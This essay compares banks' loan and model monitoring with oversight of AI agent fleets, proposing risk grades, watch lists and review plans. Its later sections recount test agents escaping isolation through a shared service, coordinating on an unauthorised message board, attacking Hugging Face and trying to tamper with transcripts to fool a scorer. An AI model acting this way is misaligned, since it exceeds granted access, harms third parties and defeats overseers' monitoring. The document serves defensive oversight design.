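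Loan officers' effort seems to depend on what they stand to lose. Guettler and co-authors studied officers at a large international bank whose pay rewarded loan volume and penalised poor performance. Officers at risk of losing their bonuses looked for more new clients and also monitored existing ones more. They changed their behaviour most towards the end of the month, when the bonus was close. The scheme worked overall, but these changes in effort over the pay cycle are a good reason to have someone else check the files.

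### A bank that might neglect some of its loans

*A mathematical treatment of bank monitoring incentives* (Pagès and Possamaï, 2012) works out how large the penalty for a default must be to keep a bank monitoring its loans. In the model, a bank manages a pool of identical loans financed by outside investors. Each loan pays a steady income until it defaults and nothing afterwards. At every moment the bank decides which loans to monitor, and it saves *B* per year on each loan it doesn't monitor. The investors see every default but not whether the bank was monitoring.

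The default risk of each loan is a hazard rate, the chance of default per unit of time given that the loan has survived so far. When *n* loans remain, a monitored loan has the hazard rate *α*ₙ, and neglect raises this to *α*ₙ(1 + *ε*). If the bank neglects *k* of the *n* loans, the pool as a whole produces defaults at the rate

*λ* = *α*ₙ(*n* + *εk*).

If a bank has 100 loans, each with a hazard rate of 2% a year, and monitors them all, it has two defaults a year on average. If neglect raises a loan's risk by half (*ε* = 0.5) and the bank neglects 20 loans, the average rises to 2.2, or one extra default every five years. The investors couldn't detect this from a year's results, because even a bank that monitors every loan has four or more defaults in about one year out of seven.

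The investors therefore have to penalise the bank for every default, whoever is to blame. Over a short time d*t*, the bank saves *B* d*t* by neglecting a loan and adds *εα*ₙ d*t* to the probability of a default. If each default costs the bank *b* in expectation, neglect doesn't pay as long as *εα*ₙ*b* ≥ *B*, which gives

*b* ≥ *B*/(*εα*ₙ).

If monitoring a loan costs $1,000 a year, the penalty has to be at least 1,000/(0.5 × 0.02), or $100,000 per default. This is 100 times the yearly saving, because neglecting a loan causes an extra default only once in 100 years on average.

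Even a diligent bank would then lose about $200,000 a year. To compensate, the contract raises the bank's promised future pay for as long as no loan defaults. The penalty has to come out of that promised pay, because the bank isn't liable for anything more. It can be a direct cut or a chance that the investors close the whole pool. If the bank expects future fees worth $400,000, a 25% chance of closure costs it $100,000. A bank that expects only $60,000 would lose too little to be deterred, even if closure were certain.

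This is why the investors pay late. *Bank monitoring incentives under moral hazard and adverse selection* (Hernández Santibáñez, Possamaï and Zhou, 2019) describes contracts of this kind, in which the bank gets nothing until its record is good enough. The better its record, the less likely a default is to end the contract. If its record is below a certain level, any default ends the contract. Banks in the model also differ in how much they value their pay, which the investors can't see. The investors can offer a contract that only the better type will accept, or two contracts designed so that each type picks the one meant for it.

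Pagès and Possamaï assume that each default may raise the risk of the remaining loans. As that risk rises, a smaller penalty per default is enough to keep the bank monitoring. If the hazard rate doubles to 4%, for example, the necessary penalty falls to $50,000, because neglect now leads to an extra default twice as fast.

US law uses a cruder incentive. After the home loan crash of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act required firms that securitise loans (pool them and sell them to investors) to keep at least 5% of the credit risk in most cases. If each loan in the example were for $1 million and a default wiped it out, a 5% share would cost the bank $50,000 per default, half the loss needed to keep the bank monitoring.

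The weakest assumption is that investors can see defaults. A bank can postpone a default by renewing a loan that the borrower can't repay, and the penalty gives it a strong reason to do so. An independent reviewer who reads renewed loans checks the records that a contract like this depends on.

### How much monitoring banks do

For a long time, economists had to infer monitoring from its supposed effects, such as the share of a loan that a bank kept. Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl (2021), in *Bank monitoring*, measured it directly in syndicated loans, in which several lenders share one large loan and a lead bank usually does the monitoring. Banks typically demanded information from the borrower at least once a month, but only about 20% of the loans involved active monitoring, meaning visits to the borrower's premises or appraisals by a third party.

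Lead banks monitored more when they had stronger incentives and when information was more valuable, as the theory would suggest. They also monitored more after a borrower's finances worsened or it drew on its credit line. Loans with more monitoring went on to have more covenant breaches and renegotiations. Banks watch weak borrowers more closely and find more breaches when they look, so this pattern doesn't show that monitoring causes breaches.

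The same problem makes it hard to show that monitoring prevents defaults. If banks monitor their worst loans most, monitored loans may default more often than others even when monitoring helps. Heitz, Martin and Ufier address this in *Bank Monitoring with On-Site Inspections* (2026), using one large bank's inspection reports for nearly 30,000 construction loans, mostly for housing, over ten years. According to a research summary by Alpha Architect, an investment firm, the bank inspected riskier loans more often, and the inspections reduced the risk of default. Construction loans are easier to monitor than many others because an inspector can see whether the builder has built the walls the bank paid for.

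Abrigo's *Study examines financial statements as loan monitoring mechanisms* summarises a working paper by Minnis and Sutherland on small business loans that averaged about $233,000. Banks asked for business tax returns for 43% of the loans and made about 10 requests a year per borrower for non-financial information. They most closely monitored firms with middling credit ratings. This makes sense if banks monitor to inform decisions, because more information is unlikely to change a bank's mind about a very safe firm or a hopeless one.

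Banks now sell most of many leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) soon after making them. Sheila Jiang, Shohini Kundu and a co-author found that banks keep monitoring the borrowers anyway, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This fits the incentive theory badly, because a bank that has sold most of a loan should have little reason to watch the borrower. The bank may need a reputation for looking after its last loan in order to sell the next one, an incentive that its share of the loan doesn't measure.

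### What it costs in staff

*How a ‘sushi circle’ approach can improve credit risk management* estimates that regular reviews of credit files and loan portfolios take up between 25% and 75% of a credit department's staffing capacity on average. The estimate comes from four practitioners who argue for replacing manual reviews with continuous digital monitoring, so they have a reason to emphasise the burden. Still, even the lower figure makes review one of the department's main activities.

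Yang and colleagues describe banks using software to rank customers by risk score and reviewing them in that order. How far down the list a bank gets depends on how much risk it accepts and how many customers its analysts can handle.

*From Forecasts to Auditable Reports* (Kim, 2026) applies this to housing guarantees in South Korea. Under a *jeonse* contract, a tenant pays the landlord a large deposit instead of most or all of the rent. A public institution guarantees the deposit and repays the tenant if the landlord doesn't. Each month, the system forecasts the share of guarantees that will fail for each combination of region and housing type. Analysts then look more closely at the riskiest of these segments rather than at individual guarantees.

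More than half of the 246 monthly results in the test were zero, and the 25 worst counted as high-risk. A model trained to minimize its average error can do well on such data by predicting low numbers everywhere, which is useless for finding trouble. Kim therefore trained the selected model with a heavier penalty for forecasts that were too low.

| Model | High-risk cases found, out of 25 | Average error, in percentage points |
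|---|---|---|
| Neural network with the smallest average error | 2 | 2.7 |
| Decision-tree model | 9 | 3.6 |
| Simple linear model | 11 | 3.9 |
| Selected model | 14 | 4.1 |

The selected model still missed 11 of the 25 high-risk segments. With an even heavier penalty, it would have found more of them, but it would also have raised more false alarms for the analysts to review. Kim chose the setting to balance missed segments against false alarms, so the number of high-risk segments the institution would overlook depended partly on the size of its staff.

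Kim also showed 51 analysts and other practitioners a sample report in which a language model explained a forecast. About 88% rated it helpful, but only 63% agreed that it let them spot errors or overstatements in the explanation. Nobody used the reports for live decisions, so the survey couldn't measure whether they made reviews faster or better.

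## Whether loan monitoring can be applied to AI fleets

A bank with thousands of business loans and a company with thousands of AI agents both have more items than their staff can examine closely. Most of the items are sound, and a few could do serious damage. Banks grade every loan, give the weakest ones the most attention and have independent reviewers check a sample of the grades. The argument for doing the same with an AI fleet has six premises, all of which are at least roughly true of loans:

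1. Reviewers can grade the items by risk.
2. The items change slowly compared with the time between reviews.
3. Failures become visible, so reviewers can correct the grades.
4. Failures are largely independent of one another.
5. An item doesn't change its conduct because somebody reviews it.
6. Reviewers can act in time to prevent much of the harm.

Some of these premises are much weaker for AI than for loans. The argument still holds only if a company can change the design to make up for that.

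### Grading a system by what it could damage

A bank can base a loan's grade on decades of earlier loans, but a company that installed an agent last month has no such history. The model's record elsewhere may not help much, because the same model can draft newsletters in one department and change the payroll in another.

The company can grade an agent's job instead of its model. US regulators take this approach to banks' mathematical models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much its output affects the bank's decisions, so similar models can present different risks at different banks. The company would ask what an agent can change, whose data it can read and whether anybody could undo its mistakes. Rough answers are good enough for planning reviews, since a fourfold error in the estimated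 fault rate adds only about 25% to the cost of a review schedule.

Access that an agent isn't supposed to have is harder to account for. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, their test environment gave them no direct internet connection, but they got out through a shared service for downloading software. A grade based on their official permissions would have been too low.

The company could base an agent's grade on everything its connected services can reach. But if every agent uses the same powerful service, all the agents will get the worst grade, and the grades won't help reviewers choose between them. The company would first have to separate the services, which would also make the agents safer.

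### Reviews that go out of date

Suppose important changes to an item happen at random, *λ* times a year on average, and reviewers examine it every *T* years. The share of the time for which the latest review still describes the item is

(1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*).

If a furniture maker's finances change in an important way once every two years, a yearly review is up to date 79% of the time. For an agent that gets a new model version, tool or set of instructions every two weeks, a yearly review is up to date only 4% of the time, and reviewers would have to examine the agent every week to reach 79%.

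Few companies could afford frequent reviews of every agent, but they have an advantage over banks. A bank may not learn for months that a borrower has lost its largest customer, whereas a company usually makes the changes to its agents itself. It can therefore require a review after each important change and review unchanged agents less often.

This doesn't help with changes that happen during a run. An agent can read a document or a message from another agent and start doing something quite different within minutes. On 11 July, the share of agents on OpenAI's unauthorised message board attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90%. Only automated monitoring can keep up with changes that fast, so human reviews of an agent can't be the main protection against them.

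### Outcomes that nobody sees

A loan has payment dates, and the bank knows when a borrower misses one. After a few years it can check whether the loans it graded as safe defaulted less often. An agent's misconduct may never be discovered, as with the agent that restarted a database using a password it had found. If the agent's grade was too low, no one has to correct it.

Having few systems makes this worse. Suppose a firm grades 50 systems as low-risk and 50 as high-risk, and each low-risk system has a 2% chance of failing in a year while each high-risk system has a 10% chance. If every failure becomes known, there is about a 6% chance that the high-risk group will have no more failures than the low-risk group, which would make the grades look useless. If only a third of failures become known, the chance of seeing this result rises to about 29%. A bank with thousands of loans in each grade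 hardly has this problem.

The firm can make up for some of the missing outcomes with planted cases and thorough reviews of randomly chosen systems. When a borrower defaults, a bank learns that the borrower ran out of money but little about the decisions that led there. When an agent fails, a firm with a complete transcript can see every step the agent took. The firm can therefore learn more from each known failure, though it will have fewer of them to study.

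### When failures come together

Loans don't fail independently either, because a recession can hurt thousands of borrowers at once. Banks use a standard method, the one-factor credit model, to calculate how bad such a year could be. The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed it in the 1980s, and the international Basel rules on bank capital use a version of it.

The model gives each borrower a hidden score that combines its own luck, *ε*, with a factor *z* that is the same for everyone:

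score = √(1 − *ρ*)·*ε* − √*ρ*·*z*.

Both *ε* and *z* follow the standard normal distribution, and a high *z* means a bad year. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly the scores of any two borrowers move together. If *ρ* is 0, only the borrower's own luck matters, and if it is 1, all the borrowers have the same score. A borrower fails if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the average failure rate and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a certain value. Solving for *ε* gives the share of borrowers that fail in a year with factor *z*:

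*p*(*z*) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ*·*z*)/√(1 − *ρ*)).

If the average failure rate is 1%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is −2.33. For a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand years, *z* is 3.09. With *ρ* = 0.15, the expression in the outer brackets is (−2.33 + 1.20)/0.92, or about −1.23, so about 11% of borrowers fail. The table gives results for other years and correlations.

| Year | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.15 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
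|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 0.6% | almost none |
| 1-in-10 bad year | 1% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 1-in-100 bad year | 1% | 6% | 35% |
| 1-in-1,000 bad year | 1% | 11% | 97% |

The Basel rules use a correlation of 0.15 for home loans. The 0.9 is an illustrative value, not a measurement, for a fleet whose members share nearly everything important, including the model's weights.

All three columns have the same average failure rate, so a company that knew only the average couldn't tell which column described its fleet. A few years of experience might also mislead it. With *ρ* = 0.9, the failure rate is below its average in about 95% of years, and the chance of ten such years in a row is 62%. A bank with *ρ* = 0.15 has a worse-than-average year about one year in three, so it is regularly reminded that its loans can fail together.

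Failures can also spread from one item to the next without a common shock, as in the loan pool that Pagès and Possamaï model. Similarly, an AI agent can pass a bad idea or a stolen password to others. If each agent that goes wrong leads an average of *R* others to do the same, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure results in an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures, including the first. This average is two for *R* = 0.5 and ten for *R* = 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the failure can spread through the whole group.

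The two mechanisms need different remedies. Isolating agents from one another reduces *R*, but does nothing about a flaw in the weights they share. Using several models gives some protection against a flaw in one of them, but doesn't stop the agents from passing on a password.

### What one fault reveals about every copy

Shared weights also make faults easier to find and repair. If a company discovers that one copy of a model deletes logs when a task is going badly, it should suspect that every other copy would do the same in that situation. By contrast, a bank that discovers one borrower has exaggerated its sales learns almost nothing about its other borrowers.

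Testing therefore takes less work too. Suppose every copy of a model has the same fault, which shows up in 1% of runs of a certain kind. A company that does 300 such runs has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, whether it runs one copy 300 times or 300 copies once each. The result also applies to a fleet of a million copies doing that kind of work. A bank that read 300 loan files, by contrast, could estimate how common bad loans are, but it wouldn't know which of its other borrowers are in trouble.

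The company can also stop or repair all the copies together. OpenAI reports that within three days of connecting its agents to the Hugging Face attack, it had shut down all known work by the family of research models mainly responsible. Six days later it found another version of the model still in light use and shut that down too. So a company can only act on every copy if it knows where they all are. Shutting down every copy also stops all the work the model was doing, which may make managers slow to give the order.

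### Seven hundred agents and one project

The Hugging Face incident is a hard test for any method that reviews agents one at a time. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident took place during OpenAI's own tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often customers' agents would behave like this.

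A reviewer who read one of these transcripts could have found many problems in it. OpenAI later tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on some of the runs from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Checks on individual runs could therefore have interrupted many of the agents.

But separate reviews would have missed that the agents were working on a common project. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget and then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A reviewer who saw only the transcript of an agent that crashed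 in such an experiment might take it for an ordinary failed run and close the case.

METR reconstructed the project by matching messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. Banks do something similar on a smaller scale when they treat several companies with the same owner as one borrower. An AI company would also have to group agents by the channels they use, including channels it never intended them to use.

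Shared weights don't fully explain which agents used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. Agents with the same weights could therefore behave very differently depending on their tasks.

Agents behaved much more alike once they were on the board. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. This suggests that a single correlation for the whole fleet would be misleading, because the correlation might be low across all the agents but very high among those with an impossible task and access to the same board. A company looking for common-cause failures should check which systems share a situation as well as which share a model.

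### Borrowers and agents that expect a review

Borrowers also change their behaviour for reviewers. In the early 1960s, the American businessman Tino De Angelis borrowed heavily against tanks of salad oil. Inspectors found oil in the tanks, but many contained mostly water with a layer of oil on top. Lenders lost well over $100 million. Other borrowers delay sending accounts that show poor results, or take out one loan to make the payments on another, so loan monitoring can't depend on borrowers being honest.

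OpenAI's agents attempted the same kind of deception because of a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers they needed. They could have submitted these for full marks, because OpenAI hadn't set up any check on how they got them. But the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they began looking for ways to fake or alter the evidence. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

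At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Expecting a review made their behaviour worse, since they might otherwise have handed in the answers and stopped. In the cases that METR saw, however, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than a person, and they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had a good chance of noticing.

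Banks deal with concealment by using evidence the borrower doesn't control, such as their own payment records. AI companies can do the same by keeping logs on machines their agents can't reach. This is harder for AI companies than for banks, because few borrowers try to tamper with a bank's records. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to change their logs after the fact, though METR found no sign that they had succeeded by 13 July.

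### Whether reviewers can act in time

A borrower may default months after it first breaks a promise to the bank, and the bank can use that time to reduce its loss. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. But a company that controls all the agents can stop them immediately, whereas a bank has to negotiate with a borrower or go to court. The company loses this advantage when its agents deal with agents that belong to other organisations.

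OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to test agents that are using a software service as a message board, but on-call staff advise that they needn't stop the run |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload the service. Responders discover that somebody has gained administrator access, and take the service offline |
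| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or see the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

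Faster reading alone wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June, because the responders already knew about the board. They seem to have lacked a rule for what to do about it, like the measures that banks attach to warning signs in advance.

There was also time for human review, since the attack started a little over two days after the new board's first messages. Actions that do harm in seconds need an automatic check before human review. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's reviewers did little to end the attack. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

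### How banks review their own models

Large banks already monitor the many mathematical models they use to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US regulators told banks to keep an inventory of these models and review each one at least once a year. Model monitoring is a closer precedent for AI fleets than loan review, because the models are software and the bank can change them.

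On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk management guidance for banks. They also withdrew separate guidance on credit scoring and on models for detecting money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no fixed review interval. The timing of reviews depends on factors such as the model's purpose and the "frequency and scope of model changes".

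How much a bank checks a model depends on how important the model is. For an unimportant model, the bank may only need to list it, track its performance and watch for changes that would make it important. The bank examines an important model thoroughly, normally before first using it. If the bank can't wait, it can limit the model's use or monitor the model more closely until the examination is complete. The regulators also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of it and have enough authority to get it changed.

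Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from all their models, including those that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. A flaw in something the models share can make several fail at once, which is known as common-cause failure. In this respect, the guidance suits AI fleets better than a method that reviews each system alone.

However, the guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine learning models, and banks still have to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. KPMG (2026) notes that the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. The guidance is also closer to advice than to a rule, because a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it.

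The old methods don't fit agents well. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into numerical estimates, which a bank can check against outcomes, for example by comparing an estimated loss with the actual loss a year later. An agent that reorganises a database makes no such estimate, so the bank has to decide what counts as a failure before it can count them.

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed how banks manage the risks of AI. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper covers how banks identify and list their AI, assess the risk of each use, validate the AI, and monitor it after deployment. It has separate sections on generative AI and on AI from other companies. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), the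 paper sets out good practices that MAS saw during the review. These practices show that some banks can apply the approach to newer AI, but the paper doesn't measure how many failures the approach prevents.

MAS then proposed guidelines for all financial institutions, with controls proportionate to the risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists 7 October 2026 as the final version's issue date, with requirements taking effect in October 2027 and October 2028.

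### Which designs carry over

| Design | Does it carry over? | What an AI company would do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second review | Yes | Have someone with no stake in the system check a sample of decisions, using a different model if software does the checking |
| Watch lists | Yes | Attach a measure to each warning sign, and carry it out within minutes or hours |
| Grades | With changes | Grade each system by what it could damage, and treat the grade as expired when the system changes |
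| Concentration limits | With changes | Limit how many important systems depend on the same model, service or instructions |
| Annual calendars | No | Start reviews after changes and warning signs, and use the calendar only as a backstop |

Concentration limits need the most rethinking. A bank might limit its lending to restaurants so that a bad year for restaurants can't ruin it. An AI company could similarly divide its systems equally between two AI models. Suppose the two groups of systems fail independently, and the one-factor model with *ρ* = 0.9 and a 1% average failure rate applies to each. In any year, each group has about a 0.7% chance that more than half of its systems fail. The chance that this happens to at least one group is about 1.4%, twice the chance for an undivided fleet, but the chance that it happens to both in the same year is only about 1 in 20,000.

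Dividing the fleet between two models makes large failures more frequent but smaller. This is a good trade if the company can survive losing half of its systems for a week but not all of them, but a bad one if any large failure would be a catastrophe. Two models also cost more to test than one, and they may still share weaknesses. In the Hugging Face incident, agents running on two different models joined the same attack, so a company that limits shared models should also limit shared channels.

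### A plan for 200 systems and four reviewers

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a firm has 200 AI systems. Twenty are high-risk because they can move money, change live systems or read sensitive records. Sixty are medium-risk, and the other 120 do work whose mistakes are easy to undo. Monitors read every transcript from the high-risk systems and samples from the rest.

The four reviewers each work on cases for six hours a day, 20 days a month, for a combined 480 hours. The firm plans to use 80% of this time and keeps the other 96 hours free for incidents.

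| Monthly work | Amount | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review every high-risk system | 20 at 6 hours | 120 |
| Review a third of the medium-risk systems | 20 at 3 hours | 60 |
| Review low-risk systems chosen at random | 10 at 2 hours | 20 |
| Review important changes | 40 at 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Read flags from the monitors | 240 at 20 minutes | 80 |
| Repeat a colleague's review | 10 at 2 hours | 20 |
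| Prepare and check planted cases | 12 at 2 hours | 24 |
| **Total** | | **384** |

The firm can keep change reviews to 40 by counting an update to a shared model once, however many systems use it, and using only automated tests to check changes to low-risk systems. If it made 80 important changes a month, the extra reviews would take 60 hours and use up most of the time it had kept for incidents, so it would have to hire someone or make fewer changes.

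Each system's entry in the inventory gives its owner, grade, permissions and date of last review, as well as the model, services and instructions it shares with others. This lets the firm find all the systems that a newly discovered fault might affect. The firm also decides in advance what to do about certain warning signs:

| Warning sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| A system uses a password or permission that isn't in its entry | Software pauses the system |
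| A serious flag on a high-risk system goes unread for four hours | Software stops the system from changing anything |
| Three systems with the same model break the same rule within a day | Reviewers pause all high-risk systems on that model and open one joint case |
| Agents exchange messages outside an approved channel | Software stops every agent that can reach the channel |

The last rule would have stopped OpenAI's run on 27 June, though such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, and it would also stop some harmless runs. Two of the four measures are included mainly because the reviewers aren't always working. Even if the four reviewers' shifts never overlapped, they would cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week, so a plan that waited for a person would leave the fleet unprotected for at least 48 hours a week.

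The firm uses a joint case to handle a common-cause failure. Suppose one shared fault affects 194 of the 200 systems, as in the 1-in-1,000 year with *ρ* = 0.9. Investigating each system for six hours would take 1,164 hours, which is all the time kept free for incidents in a year. If the reviewers instead examine 12 of the systems, confirm that they have the same fault and repair the shared part, the investigation would take about 72 hours. They would then have to check that the repair worked in the other 182 systems, which automated tests are suited to do.

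Nobody has tested this plan, and the US guidance on bank models can't substitute for a test because it excludes agents. The firm could test the plan on half of its medium-risk systems for six months, keeping its old method for the other half and planting the same kinds of fault in both. If the old method finds 50% of planted faults and the plan finds 80%, the firm would need about 40 planted faults in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six months is too short to learn much about rare common-cause failures, so the firm could also hold an unannounced drill in which it picks one model and times how long staff take to find and stop every copy.
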